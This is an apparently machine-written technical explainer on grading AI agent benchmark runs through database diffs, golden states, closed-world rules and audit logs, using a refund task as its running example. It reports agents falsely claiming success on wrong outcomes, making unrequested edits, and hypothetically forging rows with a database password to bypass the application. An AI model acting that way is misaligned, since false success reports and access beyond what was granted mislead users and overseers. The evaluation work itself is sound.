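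A run's reward is the share of its checks that pass, and a task counts as a success only if all of them pass. GPT-5.4 had an average reward of 88.4% but completed 68.3% of the tasks. Before checking, the harness tries to save open work in programs where unsaved changes could affect the result. This prevents false fails when the agent has made the right change but the file does not yet contain it. However, if the instruction tells the agent to save, the harness may save the work for it and cause a false pass.

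### Capturing changes in an existing application

OpenComputer works on test copies of programs. A company testing agents on its own product may prefer to use the live application and its current data, without letting the agent alter them. Roy and Hölzel do this with copy-on-write, where everyone reads the same data and a row is copied only when someone changes it.

In the shop, their software would rename the `refunds` table to `refunds_base` and create an empty table called `refunds_changes`. The second table has the same columns plus a session ID, an operation ID, a time and a mark for deleted rows. The software then creates a view, a stored query that behaves like a table, and gives it the old name `refunds`. The view merges the base rows with the current session's changes. When the agent's session writes to `refunds`, a trigger (code that the database runs in response to a write) puts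 the new version of the row in `refunds_changes`. The agent sees its own refund, but the base table stays as it was. Afterwards, the tester can list everything the session wrote to this table:

```sql
SELECT * FROM refunds_changes WHERE session_id = 'run-17';
```

The application has to pass the two IDs along with every agent operation. In Plane, a small component reads them from the headers of each request. The core integration took about 250 lines of code, and the recording tools another 540. Plane's agents called its API instead of clicking, so a computer-use agent's browser would have to send the headers. A delayed job would also need to carry the IDs, because it runs after the request has ended. The method intercepts only database writes, so if the shop asks a real card processor for a refund, the money still moves.

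Copy-on-write can also operate below the database. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) starts a second database server that reads the production data files but writes to a shadow copy. Using a separate server also keeps the test's in-memory data apart from production. This approach doesn't need the views and triggers, but the changes aren't labelled by session and operation.

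Roy and Hölzel score a session by comparing it with one in which someone did the task correctly. The structural score is matched / (matched + missing + extra), counted over changed rows. The content score is the average similarity of the values in the matched rows, and the default overall score is the mean of the two. Suppose the agent cancels order 1042 but refunds card B. If the comparison covers only `orders` and `refunds`, both rows match, so the structural score is 1. The order row is identical, while the refund row has the right amount but the wrong card, so the content score is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The overall score is 0.875, even though the refund went to the wrong card. Such a score can help a developer find faults, but it can't replace a pass-or-fail check.

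It did help in Plane, where five models attempted 20 workflows twice each. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.32 and 0.43. The prompts used the term "issues", but Plane's API uses "work items", and these agents often failed to find the right operation. After Roy and Hölzel added the missing term to the tool descriptions, the two models scored 0.79 and 0.98 in one further round. The change tables also showed unrequested edits. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 47 extra rows in a workflow whose reference recording contained five write operations.

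The published version works only with PostgreSQL and doesn't score what the agent reads. Roy and Hölzel leave complex triggers, such as those that set off further changes, to future work.

### Replicas of real sites

An outside tester can't install change tables in Amazon's database, so Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, built replicas of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber, with 112 tasks. Prices, availability and dates stay the same between runs. Each replica keeps its state in localStorage, a small data store inside the browser, and has special addresses for the tester: `/config` sets up a run, `/finish` shows what has changed, `/submit` captures the final state and the agent's answer, and `/clear` resets the site. Code grades tasks that change something by comparing the stored data before and after the run, while a model judges answers to questions.

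A replica also lets a tester create conditions that are hard to arrange on a live site. In the Uber replica, for example, a setting makes the search for a driver fail, so the tester can see how the agent responds.

But a replica loses much of what makes the real site difficult. Garg and colleagues removed logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. Because the state is in one browser, no other customer can buy the last item while the agent is deciding. There is also no shared server database, where delayed jobs and failed transactions could mislead an agent that trusts a confirmation banner. Roy and Hölzel add that replicas are expensive to build and soon stop matching the original. Zhou and colleagues compromised in WebArena by running open-source software that real sites use and filling it with data from real sites.

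Fixed data doesn't guarantee an accurate check either. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability on existing benchmarks, used REAL's model judge instead of the hard-coded localStorage check because the judge was more accurate.

### What counts as the state

The data a tester has to capture depends on how it will be used. The three tables and the job queue are enough to grade order 1042, but repeating a run or resuming it from the middle may require far more.

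Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code of all 71 failed runs in an old collection of 147 AppWorld runs. In one condition, they restored the declared settings, including the random seed. In the other, they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction. The table gives the number of replays that matched the original run under increasingly loose rules:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
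|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the generator admitted 26 more runs under the strictest rule, but only four more when the printed output didn't have to match. One run stayed unresolved in both conditions under the two looser rules. Most of the mismatches under the strictest rule came from login-token expiry times in the printed output. In the four runs with database mismatches, the apps had stored different rows, including different password-reset codes, but the verdict was the same.

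These results are fairly reassuring for grading, since differences in the printed text seldom reached the database. But two replays can have identical tables and still behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu found a pair that matched on output, verdict and every table row, but whose random-number generators were at different positions. When they sent the same password-reset request to both, the replies were identical but the stored rows contained different reset codes. Setting both generators to the same seed before the request removed the difference. Both codes could be equally valid, so the difference doesn't show that either replay was wrong.

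The same two replays also differed in their login tokens, which affected what the test program could do. AppWorld records logged-out tokens in memory, outside the database. In one replay, all 20 logins had produced the same token, so logging out also disabled the copy that the test program had kept, and the program got an authorization error when it tried to add a playlist. In the other, the tokens differed, so the kept copy still worked and the program could add the playlist.

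The study covers one old version of AppWorld and runs from one agent, so its counts may not carry over to other applications. Hidden state is a more general problem. Liu and Lu also describe a simulated file system whose copy looked right but no longer recorded which folder was current, so the next command created its file in the wrong place. SWE-Residual reduces this risk for some of its tasks by saving the machine's running processes along with its files.

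In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) recommend testing a restored state before drawing conclusions from a replay. One of their options is to show that restored and live runs agree on a named measure, within a margin set beforehand.

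## Writing the check on the database

Once the tester has snapshots from before and after the run, code can compare their rows to decide whether the run passes. For order 1042, the status must change from paid to cancelled, and `refunds` must gain one row with order number 1042, amount 80.00 and card A. In every correct run, the shop also gives each new row an id, records the time of each change, and puts a confirmation e-mail to the customer in `outbox`. Nothing else should change.

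Benchmarks turn a description like this into code in three main ways. They test facts about the final data, compare the final data with a correct copy, or account for every difference between the two snapshots. The same run can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Assertions on the final state

An assertion is a condition that code evaluates as true or false. In the simplest construction, the tester writes a list of assertions about the state after the run, and the run passes if all of them hold. For order 1042, the list has two entries:

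```sql
SELECT
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders
          WHERE id = 1042 AND status = 'cancelled')
  AND
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refunds
          WHERE order_id = 1042 AND amount = 80.00 AND card = 'A');
```

The first snapshot has only one use here, which is to confirm that the answer was false before the agent started.

*WorkArena* grades its record-creating tasks by checking the database. In five of them, the agent fills in a form with 1 to 26 fields, and the grading code compares the stored values with the expected ones. For tasks that order from a catalogue, it checks the items, amounts and specifications. *Website Verifiers*, Scale AI's documentation for its simulated sites, describes each such check as a table, conditions that select the records, and assertions about their values. A failed check returns the expected value, the value found and all the data searched, so a tester can see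 whether the agent wrote the wrong value or the check selected the wrong row.

Desktop programs rarely keep their data in one database, so Xie and colleagues wrote a separate script for each OSWorld task. One function fetches the relevant file, setting or browser data, and another compares it with what the task requires. To check that an agent deleted Amazon's cookies, for example, the script retrieves the browser's cookies from the virtual machine. Together, the scripts use 134 different evaluation functions. If the right answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, the script looks up the current value when grading.

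Assertions on the final state are easy to write, and by-products of the run can't cause a false fail. But an agent can change anything the assertions don't check without affecting the verdict.

### Equality with a golden state

The second construction compares the whole final database with a golden state, the database that a reference solution leaves. The author of a task writes down the actions that change data in a correct solution, a*₁ to a*ₙ. Starting from the same initial state S₀, the grader applies them one after another with the application's own transition function T:

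G₀ = S₀, Gᵢ = T(Gᵢ₋₁, a*ᵢ), and the golden state is G = Gₙ.

The run passes the database part of the check if its final state S₁ equals G. In τ-bench, as Chen describes, the grader replays the reference actions and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the resulting data. Equal databases have the same hash, and different ones almost certainly don't. The replay should run on a separate copy, because τ-bench's grading function leaves the reference solution's data in the database it has just graded.

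The complete reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the golden state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the information the customer asked for. Yao and colleagues point out that r = 1 is necessary for a good run but may not be sufficient. An agent could process a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and the final database could still match the golden state.

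A single golden state works only if the task has one correct outcome. If an instruction in τ-bench didn't name a payment method, the simulated customer could choose a different one in each run, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the result and removed any ambiguity, repeating this until they found none. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero, since the cause could be a wrong reference solution rather than a hard task.

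τ-bench also avoids a difficulty that the shop has, because its database functions are deterministic. In the shop, one correct run might issue the refund at 10:04 and another at 10:07. If the hash covers that timestamp, both runs differ from the golden state and fail. The tester has to remove generated columns before hashing and put the rows in a fixed order. If one table refers to another by a generated id, removing the id would lose the link, so the tester should replace it with a stable label, such as "first refund for order 1042".

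Removing ids can hide duplicate rows. Two refunds for order 1042 may differ only in their ids, so code that removes the ids and stores the rows in a set keeps only one, and the double refund looks like a single correct one. PostgreSQL's `EXCEPT` operator, which returns the rows in one query result that are missing from another, also discards duplicates, while `EXCEPT ALL` keeps them.

For software that agents operate by clicking, a script can perform the reference solution through the interface. WorkArena has a script for each task, written with the browser-automation tool Playwright. These scripts are mainly meant to prove that the tasks are possible and to reveal when a ServiceNow update has broken one, but the state a script leaves could also serve as the golden state.

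### Assertions on the state diff

The third construction grades the difference between the snapshots. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply it to 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents write code that calls the services' programming interfaces, but the check would work equally well after a run of clicks. For a task τ, its notation is:

| Symbol | Meaning | Order 1042 |
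|---|---|---|
| S₀ | State before the run | Both orders paid, `refunds` and `outbox` empty |
| S₁ | State after the run | Whatever the agent and the shop left |
| ΔS(τ) = Diff(S₀, S₁) | All rows inserted, deleted or updated | In a correct run, one updated order, one new refund and one new e-mail |
| A(τ) | Required assertions about the diff | The cancellation and the refund |
| F(τ) | Fields whose changes the grader ignores | Ids and timestamps |

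The paper defines the three parts of the diff for each table T, where pk is a row's primary key, the value that identifies it:

- Δ_add = T_after \ T_before
- Δ_del = T_before \ T_after
- Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

Read literally, these definitions treat whole rows as the members of each set, so they count an update three times. When order 1042 changes from paid to cancelled, the cancelled row is only in the "after" table and looks like an insertion, the paid row is only in the "before" table and looks like a deletion, and the pair also appears as a modification. A tester who implements the definitions should first match rows by primary key, then list as added or deleted only those whose key is missing from the other snapshot.

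Each assertion names a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of matching changes. On top of the assertions, Agent-Diff applies a closed-world rule: an assertion must explain every change in ΔS, or the change must involve only ignored fields. Any other change is a side effect, and the run fails. If clean(τ) is 1 for a run without side effects and 0 otherwise, and sat(a, ΔS) is 1 when assertion a holds, then

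Pass(τ) = clean(τ) · 1[sat(a, ΔS) = 1 for all a ∈ A(τ)].

The check for order 1042 could look like this:

```json
{
  "required": [
    {"diff_type": "updated", "entity": "orders",
     "where": {"id": 1042, "status": "cancelled"},
     "expected_count": 1},
    {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "refunds",
     "where": {"order_id": 1042, "amount": "80.00", "card": "A"},
     "expected_count": 1}
  ],
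  "allowed": [
    {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "outbox",
     "where": {"recipient": "customer 7", "template": "cancelled"},
     "max_count": 1}
  ],
  "ignored_fields": ["orders.updated_at", "refunds.id",
                     "refunds.created_at", "outbox.id", "outbox.created_at"]
}
```

The "allowed" list is an addition to Agent-Diff's rule, which covers required changes and ignored fields but not a whole row that may or may not appear. Without the list, the tester would have to require the e-mail or ignore every field in `outbox`. If the e-mail were required, the agent could fail because of a fault in the shop's mail system. If the fields were ignored, the agent could send anything to anyone and still pass.

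The checking code should also account for each changed column instead of each changed row. Suppose the agent cancels order 1042 and also changes its amount from 80.00 to 8.00. The first assertion still passes, and if the code then treats every change in that row as expected, it misses the altered amount. That assertion should account only for the change of status.

Agent-Diff (Pysklo et al.) leaves internal effects such as notifications and analytics out of its replicas, because an agent can't observe them through the programming interface. This makes its database changes easier to check than those of a real application, where one click in an online shop may update search indexes, stock counters and session records. To find these changes, a tester can let the application run without an agent, then run the reference solution several times and inspect each diff. Values that differ between runs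 are candidates for the ignored fields, and extra rows that appear every time are candidates for the allowed list.

### Five runs of the refund task

Suppose that five agents attempt the task and every background job has finished:

1. The first agent does exactly what the instruction requires.
2. The second submits the refund form twice, so `refunds` contains two rows of 80.00 for card A.
3. The third cancels the order but refunds it as store credit. The refund row has the right order and amount, and its card field is empty.
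4. The fourth completes the task and also cancels order 1043.
5. The fifth completes the task and sends the shop's staff an internal note, "Cancelled at customer's request", which the shop stores as a second row in `outbox`. The shop owner has no objection.

The first and last runs succeeded, and the other three failed. The table shows the results for the SQL query above, a golden state without generated columns, and the diff check as written.

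| Run | Final-state assertions | Golden state | Diff with closed-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Refund entered twice | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Refund as store credit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Order 1043 also cancelled | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| 5. Correct, with an internal note | Pass | **False fail** | **False fail** |

The final-state assertions accept the double refund because `EXISTS` is true whether one row matches or several do. The tester can fix that by counting the rows and requiring exactly one. For the fourth run, another assertion could require order 1043 to remain paid. This is manageable with two orders, but in a shop with a thousand, the agent could have cancelled any of the others, and writing an assertion for each amounts to comparing snapshots.

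The third run fails only because the query includes the card. An author who hadn't considered store credit might check only the order number and the amount, and the run would falsely pass. The diff check depends on the same detail. If its refund assertion omitted the card, it would accept the store-credit row as an explained change, so the closed-world rule doesn't compensate for describing a required change too loosely. The golden state contains every stored value, so the author doesn't have to remember to include the card.

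Agent-Diff (Pysklo and colleagues) says that its predecessor, τ-bench, checks only the target state and ignores whether the agent modified unrelated data. The golden-state result on the fourth run contradicts this. τ-bench's own definition requires the entire final database to be identical to the reference, so a second cancelled order would fail the run. The two checks differ in how they treat harmless changes and in how much they reveal about a failure.

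The note in the fifth run shows this difference. With the diff check, the tester sees an unexplained row in `outbox`, decides that messages to staff are acceptable, and adds one line to the allowed list. The fifth run then passes, and the other four verdicts stay the same. With a golden state, the tester can't list every possible wording of a note as an alternative. Leaving `outbox` out of the hash would fix this verdict, but the check would also miss a message telling the customer that no refund is due. A hash shows only that two databases differ, so the tester needs the stored rows, or a diff against them, to find the note.

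### How strict to be about other changes

*ProST* reports that an average AppWorld task involves 1.8 of the nine apps and about ten API calls, which suggests why AppWorld tests for unintended changes as well as for completion. An agent asked to send one payment in Venmo can also reach the user's e-mail, files and shopping account. A correct run leaves nearly all of that data unchanged, but a test that checks only the payment would not detect a deleted e-mail.

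In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) decide task by task whether to check for unrequested changes. Their benchmark has 600 distinct tasks on six simulated websites, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. For tasks that change data, the code checks whether records exist or are absent, what values they contain, and what the final page shows. It verifies that nothing else changed only where a task implies an exclusive change. This avoids many false fails on tasks with unpredictable by-products, but whoever writes the check has to recognise which tasks are exclusive. For example, "Cancel order 1042" implies that no other order should be cancelled, even though it doesn't contain the word "only".

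The loosest version is an inclusion rule, which requires the diff to contain the required changes and accepts any others. It resembles assertions on the final state, except that the change must have happened during the run. If it still counts the refund rows, it catches the double refund and accepts the internal note, but it also accepts the cancellation of order 1043.

Training environments can leave it less clear whether unrequested changes count against the agent. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates practice environments for agents, bases one part of the reward on how the total change in the environment relates to the user's intent, and another on the quality of the agent's communication. A builder who adopts that definition must still decide whether to penalize an extra cancelled order.

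The tester can also vary the strictness by table. In the shop, `orders` and `refunds` record money and commitments to customers, so every change there should need a reason. The check on `outbox` might allow extra messages to staff but not to customers. This takes more work than one rule for the whole database, but it limits looser checking to places where a missed change would do little harm. When the tester is unsure about a table, it is better to start with the closed-world rule, because someone can find a false fail by inspecting the unexplained row, but a false pass looks the same as a real one.

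### Several right outcomes and many spellings

Some instructions have more than one right outcome. If the customer says that either card will do, the refund assertion can accept card A or card B, but a golden-state check needs a reference database for each valid final state. A task with five independent choices between two options would need 2⁵ = 32 reference databases.

When an instruction allows choices that depend on each other, the tester should write a complete set of requirements for each acceptable outcome and pass a run that satisfies all of one set. Suppose the instruction is "Cancel the order and refund it or, if that isn't possible, open a return without a refund." A check that accepts either status for the order, and separately accepts either one refund or none, would also pass a cancelled order without a refund.

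Sometimes the assertion should test a relationship instead of matching a fixed row. If the shop allows split refunds, refunds of 50.00 and 30.00 to card A are as valid as one of 80.00. The check can require that the refunds for order 1042 add up to 80.00 and all go to card A. It would still reject the double refund, which adds up to 160.00.

The correct result of a conditional task depends on the starting state. In one Agent-Diff task, the agent must search through files on Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, where one of two copies is in the wrong place. It must delete the misplaced copy, read the other and add the tag "Latin_America" if that copy mentions Argentina. Because the tester seeded the files, the tester knows whether the condition is true, and the diff should contain one deletion and one update. Deleting the properly filed copy would violate both the assertion and the closed-world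 rule.

Even when only one outcome is correct, software and agents can write the same value in different ways. A check can normalise values, which means converting them to a common form, before comparing them. The shop's check can treat 80, 80.0 and 80.00 as the same amount, preferably by comparing whole cents, because binary floating-point numbers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. It can also convert times to one time zone.

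Monjur and colleagues had to write checks that work across writing systems. Most of their interfaces display local numerals, but the databases store standard digits and the five language versions of a site share identifiers, so one check can find the same product in every language. Before comparing a written answer, the code normalises Unicode, hidden characters and numerals. WorkArena keeps a set of acceptable answers instead, so "8.5/10", "85%" and "8.5 out of 10" all count as the same level of customer satisfaction.

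Too much normalising can make a check treat different values as equal. Reading a customer number such as 00731 as a plain number turns it into 731, which may belong to someone else. Case rarely matters in an e-mail address, but it does in a password. It is safest to normalise only values that the application itself treats as equivalent.

When τ-bench searches a free-text answer for "54.04", it also accepts a reply containing "154.04", or one that lists 54.04 among several possible amounts without choosing one. LoWAgent reduces the risk of accepting such a list by requiring the expected value and rejecting answers that contain any explicitly excluded alternative. For numbers, the tester can also extract complete amounts from the reply before comparing them, so that "154.04" no longer matches.

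### Partial credit

A single pass-or-fail verdict treats an agent that cancelled the order but forgot the refund like one that never logged in. OSWorld's reward function can therefore return a decimal between 0 and 1 when the agent has achieved part of the goal. Agent-Diff gives credit for each satisfied assertion, but only if the run is clean:

s(τ) = clean(τ) · Σ sat(a, ΔS), summed over all a in A(τ).

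The maximum score for a task is m(τ) = |A(τ)|, the number of its assertions. The score for a set of tasks is the sum of all s(τ) divided by the sum of all m(τ).

For order 1042, the maximum score is 2. An agent that only cancels the order gets 1. An agent that also issues store credit gets 0, because no assertion accounts for the store-credit row. The fourth agent satisfied both assertions but gets 0 because of order 1043. The score for the double refund depends on how the grader is coded. The refund assertion fails because it requires one row and there are two. If the grader still treats both rows as accounted for, the agent keeps one point for the cancellation. Where money is involved, it is better for the grader to treat the surplus row as a side effect, which gives the agent 0.

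Because the total divides by the number of assertions, long tasks count for more than short ones. Suppose that an agent passes a task with two assertions and satisfies none of the eight in another. It passes half of the tasks but has a score of 20%. The two measures can rank real models differently, as Agent-Diff's results without documentation show:

| Model | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
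| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.5 | 60% |

Grok scores slightly higher than Gemini, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its pass rate, which measures how often an agent finishes the job, is 15 points lower than Gemini's and also lower than GPT-OSS's. Partial credit can help a model learn during training, but it treats a half-finished task as worth something. That may not be true for a customer whose order was cancelled but not refunded.

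### Tasks that can't be done

Benchmarks include impossible tasks to test whether an agent recognises them. In OSWorld, the agent must output FAIL, and in LoWAgent it must answer "N/A". Some of LoWAgent's visual tasks are impossible because they show a picture of a product that the store doesn't sell.

Suppose the tester sets the shop's clock past the 30-day refund period and the instruction requires both a cancellation and a refund. The correct diff is then empty, apart from changes on the allowed list. But an agent that crashes on the login page also leaves an empty diff, so an unchanged database isn't enough for a pass.

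When a task is impossible and a failed attempt can change stored data, the check should require both a declaration from the agent that the task is impossible and an otherwise unchanged database. An agent might cancel order 1042, discover that the shop refuses the refund, and then correctly report that the task is impossible. The customer would then have lost both the order and the money. The published OSWorld and LoWAgent rules for impossible tasks mention only the declaration.

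An agent that always gives up would pass every impossible task. Pairing each impossible task with a possible version that differs only in the date removes this advantage, because the agent would fail the possible version.

In some tasks the agent should refuse the request as worded and do something else. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids, so the agent should propose cancelling the booking and making a new one. If the customer accepts, the golden state contains a cancellation and a new reservation, so an agent that only refuses fails.

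### Failures that leave damage behind

A pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that failed and changed nothing from one that failed and left a patient with the wrong insurance number. The user can rerun the task after the first failure, but after the second, somebody has to notice the error and repair the record. Reintjes and colleagues separate the two in LegacyWorld. They compare what the agent reported with an independent check of the final state:

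| | Final state acceptable | Final state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success: the agent did the task | Invalid success: the agent claims success but the result is wrong |
| Agent fails, stops or runs out of time | Valid failure: the monitored data is intact | Invalid failure: the agent left unintended changes |

They call the share of runs in the "acceptable" column atomicity, after the all-or-nothing rule for database transactions. Six agents attempted each task once with instructions written by experts. Converted from percentages to numbers of runs, the results are:

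| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 has perfect atomicity on LegacyWorld because it completed almost no tasks, so atomicity is useful only alongside the number of valid successes. It completed about two-thirds of OpenComputer's tasks, so its low completion rate on LegacyWorld may be due as much to that benchmark's software and prompts as to the model. The gaps among the three Claude models are too small to rank them with only one attempt per task.

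The agent reported success in 19 of the 24 runs that ended in a wrong final state. A false report of success is more dangerous than a reported failure because a user who relies on the report has no prompt to check the record.

The team then replaced the experts' instructions with ones that a model had written from a screen recording. Valid successes by Claude Opus fell from 22 to 14, but its runs with a wrong final state stayed at three. The other two Claude models and Kimi also completed fewer tasks, with no change in their number of wrong outcomes. A success rate alone would not have shown that wrong outcomes stayed constant.

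The "wrong" column includes wrong answers as well as damaged data. Eleven of the 28 tasks, such as looking up a patient, aren't meant to change anything, and an agent that reports success with a wrong record number counts as an invalid success even if every row is intact. The check can also miss errors in anything it doesn't monitor. When the task is to export a report, the main test is whether a PDF exists, and only four tasks are checked mainly by comparing database rows.

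A tester who has the state diff can make a similar distinction without the agent's report. If all required changes are present and every other change is allowed, the run succeeded. If the diff is empty apart from allowed changes, the run failed and left the data untouched. Anything else is a failure that altered the data. In the shop, the double refund, the store credit and the cancellation of order 1043 belong in the last group.

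An agent might cancel order 1042 and then stop with the task unfinished. Agent-Diff would give that run half the available points, because the task required every change it made. But the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Whether a partly completed task counts as progress or damage depends on whether someone can safely continue from where the agent stopped, and whoever writes the check has to decide that for each task.

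## Using audit logs to check order, authorship and timing

Suppose an agent clicks the wrong line in the shop's order list and cancels order 1043. It notices the mistake and restores the order with an Undo link, then cancels order 1042 and refunds 80.00 to card A. The shop writes a cancellation e-mail only after the Undo link has expired, so `outbox` contains only the message about order 1042. Order 1043 is marked as paid in both snapshots. Its `updated_at` value has changed, but the diff check ignores that column, so the run passes.

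The shop's audit log for the same run shows the mistake:

| seq | time | actor | route | action | order_id | details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:41 | agent | web | view | 1043 | |
| 2 | 10:02:55 | agent | web | cancel | 1043 | paid → cancelled |
| 3 | 10:03:20 | agent | web | restore | 1043 | cancelled → paid |
| 4 | 10:03:48 | agent | web | view | 1042 | |
| 5 | 10:04:02 | agent | web | cancel | 1042 | paid → cancelled |
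| 6 | 10:04:30 | agent | web | refund | 1042 | 80.00, card A |

Snapshots record the net effect of a run, so they miss changes that cancel out and don't show the sequence of events. Suppose the shop requires agents to cancel an order before refunding it, because the warehouse may still ship an order that is marked as paid. An agent that refunds first leaves the same rows in the database.

A log can also record who acted and how many times. If a staff member issues the refund before the agent can, `refunds` contains the right row and a state check credits the agent. If the agent submits the refund three times and the shop rejects two as duplicates, the table still contains only one row.

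Some actions change no rows. An agent that opens a stranger's order has read private data, and one that reports the right patient number without opening the patient's record may have guessed. How a row was written also matters, because a row that an agent forges with the database password looks the same in `refunds` as one the shop's software wrote.

### Writing the log assertion

A log assertion is a condition on recorded events. For order 1042, it could look like this:

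```sql
SELECT
  COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE action NOT IN ('view', 'note')) = 2
  AND COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE action = 'cancel' AND order_id = 1042) = 1
  AND COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE action = 'refund' AND order_id = 1042) = 1
  AND MIN(seq) FILTER (WHERE action = 'cancel')
    < MIN(seq) FILTER (WHERE action = 'refund')
  AND BOOL_AND(route = 'web')
FROM audit_log
WHERE run_id = 'run-17' AND actor = 'agent';
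```

The first condition applies the closed-world rule to events. Apart from viewing pages and leaving internal notes, which the shop owner accepts, the agent may take only two actions. In the run above it took four, so the query returns false, although the other conditions would all have passed. The `WHERE` clause counts only the agent's actions, so a refund by a staff member doesn't satisfy the assertion.

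Whether the run should fail is a separate decision. Order 1043 was cancelled for 25 seconds, and if nothing depended on it in that time, the customer got exactly what they asked for. But the warehouse could have sold the last item to someone else while the order was cancelled, and an owner deciding whether to let the agent handle live orders would want to know that. Unless the instruction or a shop rule forbids temporarily cancelling the order, it is better to report the state and log verdicts separately.

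Log assertions can also penalise agents for taking a correct route, as the step-by-step comparisons in early benchmarks did. Each condition should therefore come from the instruction or the shop's rules. If the shop allows the refund and the cancellation in either order, the tester should delete the comparison of `seq` values.

### Four kinds of log

The audit log above is an application audit trail, which the shop's own code writes. Most applications can produce at least three other logs, and each would record the refund differently.

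| Log | What writes it | Entry for the refund | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application audit trail | The shop's code, wherever a developer added logging | The agent's account refunded 80.00 to card A | Actions that no developer thought to log, and anything that bypasses the shop |
| Web access log | The web server, for each request | `POST /orders/1042/refund`, a time and a status code | The contents of the form, including the amount and the card |
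| Database triggers or change capture | The database, for each changed row | A new row in `refunds` with all its values | Reads, and which of the shop's users made the change |
| Session event log | Code in the web page | A click on "Refund" and the text "80.00" in a field | Whether the server accepted the request |

An access log records page views as well as writes, except when the browser loads a page from its own cache instead of requesting it from the server. An "OK" status code is weak evidence of success, since many applications also return it with pages that report an error.

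A trigger writes its log row in the same transaction as the change it records, so if the shop rolls back a refund, the rollback also removes the log row. Change capture reads the journal that the database keeps for crash recovery, and in PostgreSQL it delivers only committed changes. Neither method records a refund that the card processor refused, but the access log still contains the agent's request. PostgreSQL's change capture also omits most of an updated row's old values by default, so the tester has to configure it to include the full old row to see that "cancelled" replaced "paid".

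Database logs often don't show whether the agent made a change, because a web application usually connects to the database with one account for all its users. The shop can solve this by passing the user's name with each transaction, much as Roy and Hölzel's software passes a session ID.

If a database trigger logged a new row in `refunds` but the shop's audit trail has no matching entry, something wrote to the table without going through the shop. Comparing the two logs after every run can catch an agent that uses the database password to do this.

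### Checking clicks together with stored data

Scale AI's simulated sites automatically keep a log of session events. It contains button clicks with each button's ID, values typed into forms, page navigations, and choices in dropdown lists, checkboxes and radio buttons. A tester can combine checks on this log with checks on the database state in a single task.

For a purchase, a state check can require an empty `cart_items` table and a log check can require a click on "Submit". In the e-mail simulation, a log check can require that the agent opened the "Q4 Budget Allocation" thread. A query for new or edited messages wouldn't show whether it did.

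A log check for a click on the refund button would pass the run in which the shop displayed its "Refund submitted" banner and then rejected the refund, because the agent did click the button. Only the state check can fail that run. Log checks can also be too narrow. If the shop has one "Cancel" button in the order list and another on the order page, a check for one button's ID would fail agents that used the other.

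### Recording the state at every step

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* also records what happened between clicks. Its benchmark, WEBSTEP, models each website as a Markov decision process with a deterministic rule T, where s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t) for state s_t and action a_t. Each state consists of the agent's position in the interface (including the page, filters and any open windows) and the facts that the site has revealed to the agent, such as a product's price or seller.

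When the agent clicks or types, the page forwards the input to this model instead of updating itself. The model computes the next state, and the site draws the new page from that state. The benchmark can therefore save the exact sequence of states and actions without anyone labelling screenshots.

In one task, the agent must find Finley Clark's message and react with a fire emoji. The agent Fara never found the message, while GUI-Owl reached the right thread but added the wrong emoji. A final-state check fails both in the same way. To separate these failures, WEBSTEP counts the target as found if it was the last item whose detail page the agent opened before first attempting the final action. The benchmark then calculates how often agents that found the target also completed the task.

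| Agent | Tasks completed | Found the target | Completed once found | Relevant facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

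The three small agents have similar completion rates, but UI-TARS finds the target more often than GUI-Owl and then makes more mistakes with it. Multiplying the two middle percentages gives almost all of each agent's completion rate. Fewer than 1% of runs succeeded when the target wasn't the last item the agent had opened.

That is partly because many of the benchmark's tasks include decoys, which match the target's title, price and category in the search results but have a different seller or delivery policy on the detail page. An agent that never opens the detail page can pick the right product only by luck. A log of reads is useful evidence in such tasks but may add little when a task names its target directly.

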